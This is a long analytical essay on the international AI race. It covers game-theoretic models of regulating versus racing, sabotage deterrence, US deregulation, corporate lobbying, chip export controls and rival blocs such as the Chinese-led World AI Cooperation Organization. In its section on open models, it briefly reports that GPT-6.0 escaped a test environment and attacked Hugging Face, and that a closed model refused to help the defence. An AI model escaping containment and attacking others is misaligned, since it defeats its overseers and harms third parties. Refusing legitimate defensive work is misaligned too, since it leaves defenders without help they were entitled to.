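A government may want strict safety rules for AI and still loosen them because it expects a rival to go ahead without any. If the rival reasons the same way, both countries end up with less safety than either wanted. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that only wants to be safe can build fortresses, which threaten nobody, but if the same weapons serve for attack and defence, its neighbours have to guess what it intends.

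AI makes the guessing difficult because the same model can find software flaws for its owner to repair or exploit. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors looking for military systems would therefore see a country's economic secrets too. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on distinct hardware or watermarks for military AI. This would give inspectors something to look for, but a cheating government could run military software on unmarked machines.

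The dilemma is also milder if states can check each other's restraint. Sarah Kreps points out in the same collection that states can count missiles by spy satellite, while progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Outsiders can still monitor chips and energy use, which would show that a large data centre was running, but not whether its engineers were testing one model for safety or training the next. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to verify than a promise to test carefully.

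### A game with two governments

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how much the choice between regulating and racing depends on trust, hostility and beliefs about danger. Two equally capable governments are each developing a powerful AI system, and each can regulate or race. A government that regulates builds its system safely but slowly. For each government, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1−e, and a disaster is worth 0. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a government would lose if its rival won. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it always wins, but with probability r its system causes a disaster.

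When both regulate, each expects 1−e/2. A government that races alone expects 1−r. The table shows what one government can expect if e is 0.4.

| What the governments do | Risk of disaster (r) is 0.1 | Risk of disaster (r) is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both regulate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It races and its rival regulates | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Both race | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| It regulates and its rival races | 0.54 | 0.42 |

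At a risk of 0.1, each government does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both regulated than if both raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 0.3, a government that expects its rival to regulate should regulate too (0.80 against 0.70). If it expects the rival to race, it should also race (0.56 against 0.42), because regulating alone would not make a disaster any less likely. This is a coordination game, or stag hunt. Joining the race could, however, lead both sides to take less care over safety. If that raised the risk from 0.3 to more than 0.475, the government would do better to regulate.

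Trust can prevent the race only in the more dangerous case. At a risk of 0.3, a government should regulate if it is more than about 58% confident that its rival will do the same, so inspections that raised its confidence from 50% to 70% would change its decision. At a risk of 0.1, even certainty would not be enough, and the two governments would need a way to punish cheating.

Enmity makes restraint harder, since a government gains by racing alone whenever the risk, r, is less than half the enmity, e. If e rose from 0.4 to 0.8, a risk of 0.3 would no longer deter anyone. Beliefs matter as much, because officials act on the risk they perceive. If e stays at 0.4 and one government puts the risk at 0.1 while the other puts it at 0.3, the first will race whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will race too, despite thinking the danger serious.

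### Whether a greater danger stops the race

Published models disagree about this. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two kinds of game. In their model, the first country to build artificial general intelligence gains A, the other gains B, and both pay a cost c if either has accelerated. A cautious country still has a chance x of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

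(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. A shared cost below 2 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost above 2 makes mutual caution stable.

In a version with many rounds, the countries also earn money from ordinary AI while they wait. If the shared cost is 1, accelerating is still tempting. When general intelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can remain cautious as long as caution earns them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating. When the chance is 50%, caution has to earn them at least 1 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as officials grow more convinced that general intelligence is close.

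In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add a difference in ability between the two countries. They study superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work, and assume that racing towards it carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are equally able and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A country would pause alone only if a catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

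The result changes when one country has a clear lead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries pause, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard races, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. Once a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the laggard pauses too. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their "pause" is also milder than the word suggests, since one side still wins, only more slowly and safely.

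*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose a working system is worth 10, costs 1 to deploy and has a 70% chance of being safe, while a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each country. A government that deploys first can expect −24. If it waits and its rival deploys an equally risky system, it can expect −30, so it deploys even though it expects a loss. A larger disaster wouldn't change the decision, because the government faces the same 30% chance of it either way. If the loss were 1,000, the figures would be −294 and −300, and deploying first would still be better by 6.

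The models conflict because governments face different alternatives in each. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a government can choose caution while its rival might still do the same. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the government waits, as in the bottom two rows of the table above. Danger can therefore restrain governments only while they believe the race is avoidable.

In Tan's model, fear of disaster can also speed up a race. Suppose a government thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 if the government deploys first and 30 if its rival does. This gives the government an added reason to deploy first, which grows with the size of the disaster it fears. Sharing the benefits has the opposite effect. If the loser received 40% of them, a system would have to be worth five times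 as much before anyone gained by deploying first.

The answer also depends on whether restraint means building the system carefully or not building it at all. A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates that if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable. Restraint in the post means that nobody builds the system, so nobody loses the race, and how much a government would hate to lose doesn't affect that threshold. In the worked game, governments that regulate still build the system, so one of them still loses and enmity matters. A hostile rival might therefore accept a complete halt more readily than a careful race, if it could verify the halt.

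*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds that rival governments face a prisoner's dilemma at every level of danger, but it assumes that they care only about relative capability, so no danger could stop them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) object to this kind of reasoning, arguing that a state that races to survive should also care that the race could end in war or in loss of control over the AI.

Limited experimental evidence gives some support to the pessimists. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race over several rounds. They did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind explained more about those choices. However, both risk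 levels were far above what most officials would expect, and losing a game in an experiment has few consequences.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

If uncertainty about a rival drives a race, better intelligence might be expected to calm it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that it can do the reverse. Each team in their model draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

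| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because no team can tell that it is in a close contest. When both teams know everything, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 1 or more would let it take every precaution. More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. In the table's top row, five ignorant teams instead of two would raise it from zero to 60%.

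In the model, the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore lets the weaker side win sometimes. It calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. In its formula, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. The paper finds that when both sides' capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, so in other races public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

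Ignorance about a rival can also be dangerous, because a government may race against a competitor that is making little progress. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They completed the work partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

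More information is therefore most dangerous when it reveals a close race for a decisive advantage between governments that fear each other. American and Chinese officials can already compare their countries' public models. These comparisons are probably more dangerous for hacking than for factory automation, because hackers can use a small lead immediately.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain a race without a treaty. It argued that no state would try to gain dominance through AI if it expected rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by attacking data centres. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.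 For mutual regulation to hold in the worked game at a risk of 0.1, the threat of sabotage would have to reduce the value of racing alone from 0.90 to less than 0.80.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object that this is stable only if rivals can see each other's projects and reach them. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but may not hold later. A project would also need security that keeps terrorists from stealing the model but still lets a rival state interfere.

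The threat of sabotage may also undermine these conditions. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, lists hardening and concealing facilities among the ways to avert an attack. A government that took the threat seriously would have strong reason to do both, and its rival might then strike before the project was hidden. Barnett and Scher, whose institute wants an international halt to frontier AI, rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

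Leaders would be less tempted to strike first if they thought they could tolerate falling behind in AI. James Fearon argues in the same collection that even very capable AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, so a nuclear power that fell behind could still deter an invasion. But as Mueller's chapter implies, a mistaken belief that nuclear deterrence was about to fail could start the same crisis as a correct one.

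### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps argues, unusually, that accelerating AI development could make relations between states more stable. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before general intelligence arrives in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have or how they would react. The years from 1945 to 1962 were like this, with repeated crises between nuclear-armed states that misread each other. A shorter transition would leave less time for mistakes. Afterwards, governments could use AI to predict how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Kreps says this would hold only with moderate transparency, such as published test results and open information about computing power.

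Her opponent in the collection, Miles Brundage, replies that speed makes AI less safe. Leading laboratories used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 external testing typically took days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

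The strongest objection concerns the transparency that Kreps's argument requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy, so speed is likely to destroy that transparency. Kreps recognises that a state may suffer if it discloses its progress and its rival does not. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that even full disclosure by both sides could be harmful in a close and highly decisive race. Her argument works best for a technology whose benefits are large but slow to become a military advantage, but states have less reason to race for such a technology.

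### The American turn of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The AI Action Plan, published in July, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the plan's main proposals as removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government.

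This was a real policy shift, because the government chose faster development over a safety rule that conflicted with it. The shift lasted, since testing remained voluntary under the order Trump signed in June 2026 after the release of Claude Mythos.

The Republican Party had promised to revoke Biden's order in its platform of July 2024, so DeepSeek's R1, which appeared on the day Trump revoked it, cannot have caused the decision. Chinese progress did give the administration a new argument for the revocation, which is why the race models seem to explain it easily. Responding to R1, David Sacks, still an adviser at the time, defended the revocation by saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

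Biden's policy is a more serious problem for the view that rivalry decides how much a government regulates, because two administrations faced the same rival and made opposite choices about domestic rules. Biden's officials were at least as preoccupied with China, and some thought the first country to build general intelligence would gain a lasting advantage. They restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and introduced safety reporting at home a year later.

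Different beliefs about danger could explain this. In the worked game, a government that puts the risk of disaster at 2% will race whenever its enmity toward its rival exceeds 0.04, so even slight hostility is enough. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect artificial general intelligence soon. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of its imminent arrival "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Officials who think a technology is unlikely to be decisive or catastrophic see safety rules as a burden with no benefit.

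Even then, the models don't explain why the administration dropped this particular rule. Reporting test results takes some work but probably doesn't slow a large company much. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, x would be close to one half with or without the rule, and repealing it would hardly improve the country's chance of winning. Dislike of regulation, and of Biden's policies in particular, better explains the revocation. Rivalry explains more about the Action Plan's support for data centres and exports, which could affect the country's position.

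Roussel and colleagues cite Biden's order as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and infer that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But Trump had revoked that order more than a year before they published. The change of government reversed the policy despite concern among researchers and the public.

### How companies used the rivalry

American technology companies were citing China as a reason not to regulate them long before ChatGPT. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which suggested answering calls to break up Facebook by saying that this "strengthens Chinese companies". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces the argument through later debates on antitrust, privacy and AI. In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed that several antitrust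 bills endangered national security. Twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar claim, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The companies often described China as a place without rules for technology firms, even as Chinese regulators were punishing Alibaba.

Companies made the same argument about AI. In 2024 a Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used the rivalry to support requests on data centres and copyright. According to Transformer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China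 had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

This shows that companies used the argument, but not how much it achieved. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so the argument did not persuade senators to block states from regulating AI.

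Companies also disagree about what the rivalry requires. Anthropic has used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia has used it to argue for selling chips to the whole world. Because the rivalry can be used to support such different policies, it can't by itself explain which one a government adopts. Appealing to it seems to work best when officials already want the same policy, as Trump's did.

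Transformer also doubts that China is racing towards general intelligence. The publication's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported several sides of this debate, including OpenAI and the research centres that influenced Biden's chip controls.

Even a mistaken belief in a race can help to create one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's remark, but it fits a security dilemma, in which American talk of dominance would weaken the Chinese officials and experts most likely to favour restraint.

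### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether dropping safety rules helps them. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it depends on: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster without them improves national security.

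Abiri notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a country should not give up lasting safety for a lead that lasts only months. His argument is persuasive for most economic uses of AI, but less so for hacking. A fast-moving rival can also be a reason to hurry, since a country that slows down may lose its lead sooner.

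His evidence that rules do little to slow innovation comes largely from other industries. Research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness, and some companies responded by improving their products. But carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, while AI laboratories may release several models in a year, so a three-month delay would set them back proportionately more. The comparison is more useful for rules that set a clear standard and let companies decide how to meet it.

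Abiri's strongest argument is about security. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually to leave governments with AI systems they can't control. A country faces these dangers even if its own companies are ahead. A terrorist could use an American model against Americans, and a rival could steal a model that its developer had failed to protect.

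But the same argument doesn't justify every safety rule. If a rule slows a country down and its rival keeps racing, the government faces the choice in the bottom rows of the table, where joining the race is usually the better option. Abiri avoids that choice by arguing that good regulation doesn't slow a country down, but this is true of only some rules. Requiring laboratories to protect their models from theft helps preserve a lead. Requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders protects the population without delaying any AI model, so a government has reason to keep that rule whatever its rival does. A government will find it much harder to require months of safety testing before each release if a close rival doesn't.

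## What a bloc offers a government and what it costs

A government worried about a rival can build faster, look for partners, or do both. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 after its American ally had shut it out of nuclear weapons work, while France brought other countries into the Eureka research programme because European industry was behind. In 2023 the British government gathered governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of frontier models, although the leading developers were mostly American. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* credits that process with starting a network of national AI safety institutes.

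In return for an alliance, a government may have to supply its partners with technology, consider their wishes when it writes rules, or stop its own companies from selling to the other side.

### Three theories of why states join

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states usually ally against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. A state is more threatening if it is powerful, nearby, well equipped to attack and seems aggressive. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States against the weaker but closer Soviet Union. Weak states sometimes side with the threatening power instead, especially when no ally can help them. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that Japan and India, which have territorial disputes with China, will prefer American technology even when Chinese technology is cheaper. It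 predicts little about countries that fear neither China nor the United States.

James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) treats an alliance as an exchange. In his theory, security is a state's ability to keep what it has, and autonomy is its freedom to pursue changes it wants. A strong state can protect a weak one in return for military bases or influence over its policy. Suppose each state judges its position by multiplying its security by its autonomy. A small state with 2 units of security and 8 of autonomy scores 16, and a large one with 8 and 4 scores 32. If the small state trades 2 units of its autonomy for 2 units of the large state's security, its score rises to 24 and the large state's to 36. Two equal states with 5 units of each would both fall from 25 to 21 if they made the same trade. Morrow therefore expected unequal alliances to form more easily and last longer, and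 his data on how long alliances lasted supported him.

For AI, security would include a dependable supply of chips and protection from hacking. In exchange, a partner would lose some autonomy, perhaps by giving up Chinese equipment or accepting American inspections of its data centres.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman point out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that international networks tend to run through a few hubs, because people want to join the network that everyone else uses. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions. The supply chain for advanced chips has similar hubs. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines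 that print their finest details. American law reaches much of this chain because companies throughout it use American software and components.

| Theory | Whom a leading state should recruit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of threat (Walt) | States that fear its rival | Members that fear neither side |
| Security for autonomy (Morrow) | Weaker states that will change policy in return for supply or protection | Members that give up nothing |
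| Control of hubs (Farrell and Newman) | States that own part of the chokepoint | Members with no place in the supply chain |

### When a bloc is worth its price

The theories suggest four conditions under which a government should want a bloc. The simplest is that it lacks something it needs. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan, memory chips from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. China depends on foreign computing power. In the Asia Society report on the 2026 World AI Conference, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on international hardware they access through partners abroad.

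A government may also need foreign customers. A model costs the same to train however many countries use it, so extra users help pay for the next one. Graylin found that Chinese users pay little for AI except for video generation, and that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories.

Fear of being cut off is a third reason to join a bloc. Suppose losing access to foreign chips would cost a country $100 billion, and building a replacement industry would cost $20 billion. The government should build the industry if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. If four such countries split the cost equally, each should join if it thinks the chance is above 5%. Each time a government uses a chokepoint, other governments raise their estimates of that chance, which gives them a reason to help build the alternative. In 2018 an American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese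 maker of telecoms equipment, nearly closed the company. Kristy Loke writes in the Asia Society report that within weeks Xi Jinping told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

Finally, a government may want common rules. If other countries adopt its technical standards, its companies can sell the same product in all of them, while foreign competitors have to redesign theirs. The standards become more valuable as more countries adopt them, so the founder of a standards body has reason to ask little of new members, whereas a supplier of scarce chips can ask for much more.

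### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation on 26 July 2025 at that year's conference in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the Chinese government presented the organisation as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the gap in AI.

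On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. None was a major Western democracy. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists ten African and twelve Asian states among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and other governments sent deputy prime ministers or senior officials, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

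The agreement creates a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international bodies as observers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, gives these details. The organisation's first priority is building members' AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It also aims to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more technical functions, including harmonising standards and making different countries' systems work together.

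Members promise very little. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the founding in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) and said three days after the signing that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. A member can therefore still buy American chips and sign American agreements.

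Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In August SESEC wrote that the organisation was still settling its leadership. China became the first member to ratify the agreement on 6 November. Three days later Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who said the organisation had 38 founding members and was not yet fully running.

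After sixteen months, the organisation had a treaty, a headquarters city and a list of members, but no reported programme of its own. In July Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres and a weather-warning system, but these are Chinese commitments, which China could have made without a new organisation.

### A rival institution or development aid

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a Caixin report, describes the organisation as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Graylin reports a more suspicious view, that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN process produces anything binding. SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad. Most members have little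 technical capacity, so an open forum could adopt Chinese standards by default.

The other reading is that the organisation exists to do what its work programme describes. The programme's training, technical help and access to AI are close to what the UN wants to fund for poorer countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. His presence is weak evidence about China's purpose, since a UN leader has good reason to keep any such body close to the UN.

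Graylin thinks the first reading is right about the intention and the second about the substance. The arithmetic supports him on the substance. Five thousand training places over five years is 1,000 a year, so even if China reserved them all for the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. That is useful to a small ministry, but it won't make a country dependent on China.

The case for a rival institution depends more on standards, which cost little to write and can influence purchases for decades. If members began to require features that only Chinese products had, the organisation would be building a bloc, even with a tiny budget. If it adopted existing international standards, or let members use its help to buy from anyone, its work would look more like aid. By November it had not done enough for anyone to judge which it was doing.

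Its size is also less impressive than it sounds. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members in August covered nearly half the world's land and population. Their national populations add up to about 40% of the world's, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

Walt's theory explains why Russia, Iran and Cuba might join a Chinese body, but it fits Kenya or Indonesia poorly. Morrow's theory better explains why the terms are so light. China offers its partners little security, and they give up almost no autonomy in return. This arrangement attracts members quickly, but it gives them little reason to side with China when doing so would harm their own interests.

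### American chips, allies and exports

The American government started by denying China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, stopping sales of both in October 2022. If it had acted alone, American companies could have lost sales while Japanese and Dutch firms kept theirs, so it negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments, and each introduced its own controls in 2023. The Cairo Review says both joined unwillingly under American pressure and still resist some of the terms. This fits the theory of hubs well, since the countries that mattered most were those that owned parts of the chokepoint.

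In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the idea to the whole world. Under its rule on the "diffusion" of AI, 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to start complying. It had already banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules, but allowed them again that summer. The opening for the more powerful H200 followed in January 2026, and the limits on renting computing power abroad came in November. Paul Triolo, who also wrote for the Asia Society, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Moonshot used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. The November limits are meant to block this kind of access, but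 they will work only if the countries that host the data centres cooperate.

The controls have hurt Chinese laboratories without stopping them. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that engineers lost time adapting models to them. According to projections made for Congress, a Chinese equivalent of the H200 chip will arrive in 2028. Graylin concludes that the controls do real harm, but that tightening them further has less and less effect because Chinese companies have reorganised to cope with them.

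The Cairo Review is more hostile to the controls. It estimates their cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and blames them for blocking international work on AI safety. It does not show how it reached that total, and its author has written on the subject with Graylin, so their criticisms are not independent. Some losses are easy to confirm, such as the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took on H20 chips and commitments after the April 2025 ban.

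The target can also use its own chokepoints. China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year under a trade truce. The State Department launched Pax Silica that December, partly to make such pressure less effective. Members sign a declaration agreeing to work together on minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and to reduce dependence on suppliers that might coerce them. The declaration is a political statement, with no court or penalties. When India signed on 20 February 2026, the other signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Singapore, Israel, Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

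None of these eleven states was among the 37 members of the Chinese-led organisation in August. The two groups recruit for different reasons, although the split makes them look like opposing blocs. Pax Silica brings together states that have factories, minerals, money or energy, while the Chinese organisation takes any state that wants help.

The American AI exports programme is aimed at customers. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, data systems, models, security and applications, for uses such as health care or farming, to be sold to particular countries or regions. If the government selects a package, it can help with loans, guarantees, investment and diplomacy. Companies still have to obey export controls, so a customer may not get the chips it wants. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios,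 the president's science adviser, said that the programme would also bring leading companies from partner countries into the packages. This would address a common objection to buying a complete American system, that local firms get no part in it.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Training, technical help and a voice in common standards | Almost nothing |
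| Pax Silica | A place in an allied supply chain | Political commitment to reduce risky dependence |
| American AI exports programme | A full AI system, with possible government finance | Purchase of American technology and compliance with export controls |

These American arrangements fit Morrow's theory better than the Chinese organisation does, because each side gives something substantial. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in a July 2026 headline that the United States had relaxed chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after its support in the Iran conflict. If that support led to the relaxation, the American government was trading access to computing power for military cooperation. A government that makes such trades can't use chip controls purely to slow a rival, since each exception adds a place from which chips or computing power might reach that rival.

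### Free models as foreign policy

China cannot offer other countries enough advanced chips, but it can offer good models. A foreign developer who downloads an open-weight model can adapt it to a local language, run it without sending data abroad, and keep using it if relations with China worsen. Chinese companies can then earn money by hosting the model or selling related services. Chinese open-source models had more than 10 billion downloads by July 2026, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026), though downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because software can fetch the same model repeatedly.

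Open release attracts partners because it removes the power that Farrell and Newman describe. The Chinese government cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model running on someone else's computers. It can withhold only later versions, hosted services and technical help. In Morrow's terms, the user gains capability while giving up almost no autonomy, so it has good reason to accept the offer but little reason to feel bound by it.

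An episode in the summer of 2026 showed why a buyer might value this independence. OpenAI's GPT-6.0 escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. According to the Asia Society report, a closed American model refused to help with the defence, and the defenders used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

Users of the largest open models still need chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take 2,800 gigabytes, so a user needs 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to hold the model in memory. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut this to ten. A country that adopts the model may therefore buy its hardware from Nvidia and remain exposed to American export controls. The two blocs' products are partly complementary, and a government can use both.

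Observers disagree about whether open release is a government strategy. Loke sees a long-term commitment to openness that began under American sanctions, and thinks Chinese leaders do not regard a lead of a few months in frontier AI as decisive. The laboratory leaders Graylin met gave commercial reasons for releasing their models. They reported no official pressure to close them, and described Alibaba's choice to keep some models closed as a business decision. Both accounts can be true if companies release models to find customers and the government allows it because foreign users are useful.

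### The proposed limits on Chinese exports

The same month Xi praised openness in Shanghai, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had already talked with large technology companies about limiting foreign access. Graylin saw three possible explanations for why this differed from what laboratory leaders told him. The companies might not yet know about the plan, officials might disagree among themselves, or the plan might be narrower than a general end to open models.

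The plan became public on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published proposed changes to China's catalogue of controlled technologies. The catalogue lists banned exports and restricted ones, which need a licence. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. It would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The proposal also covers large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

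This was a proposal, and China Daily's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) presented it as one. Graylin's third explanation now looks the most likely, since most Chinese models would fall below the threshold. But the threshold would cover the models that matter most for China's reputation, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. Developers could also easily avoid it by building models slightly under 2 trillion parameters, unless the ministries also applied the capability test.

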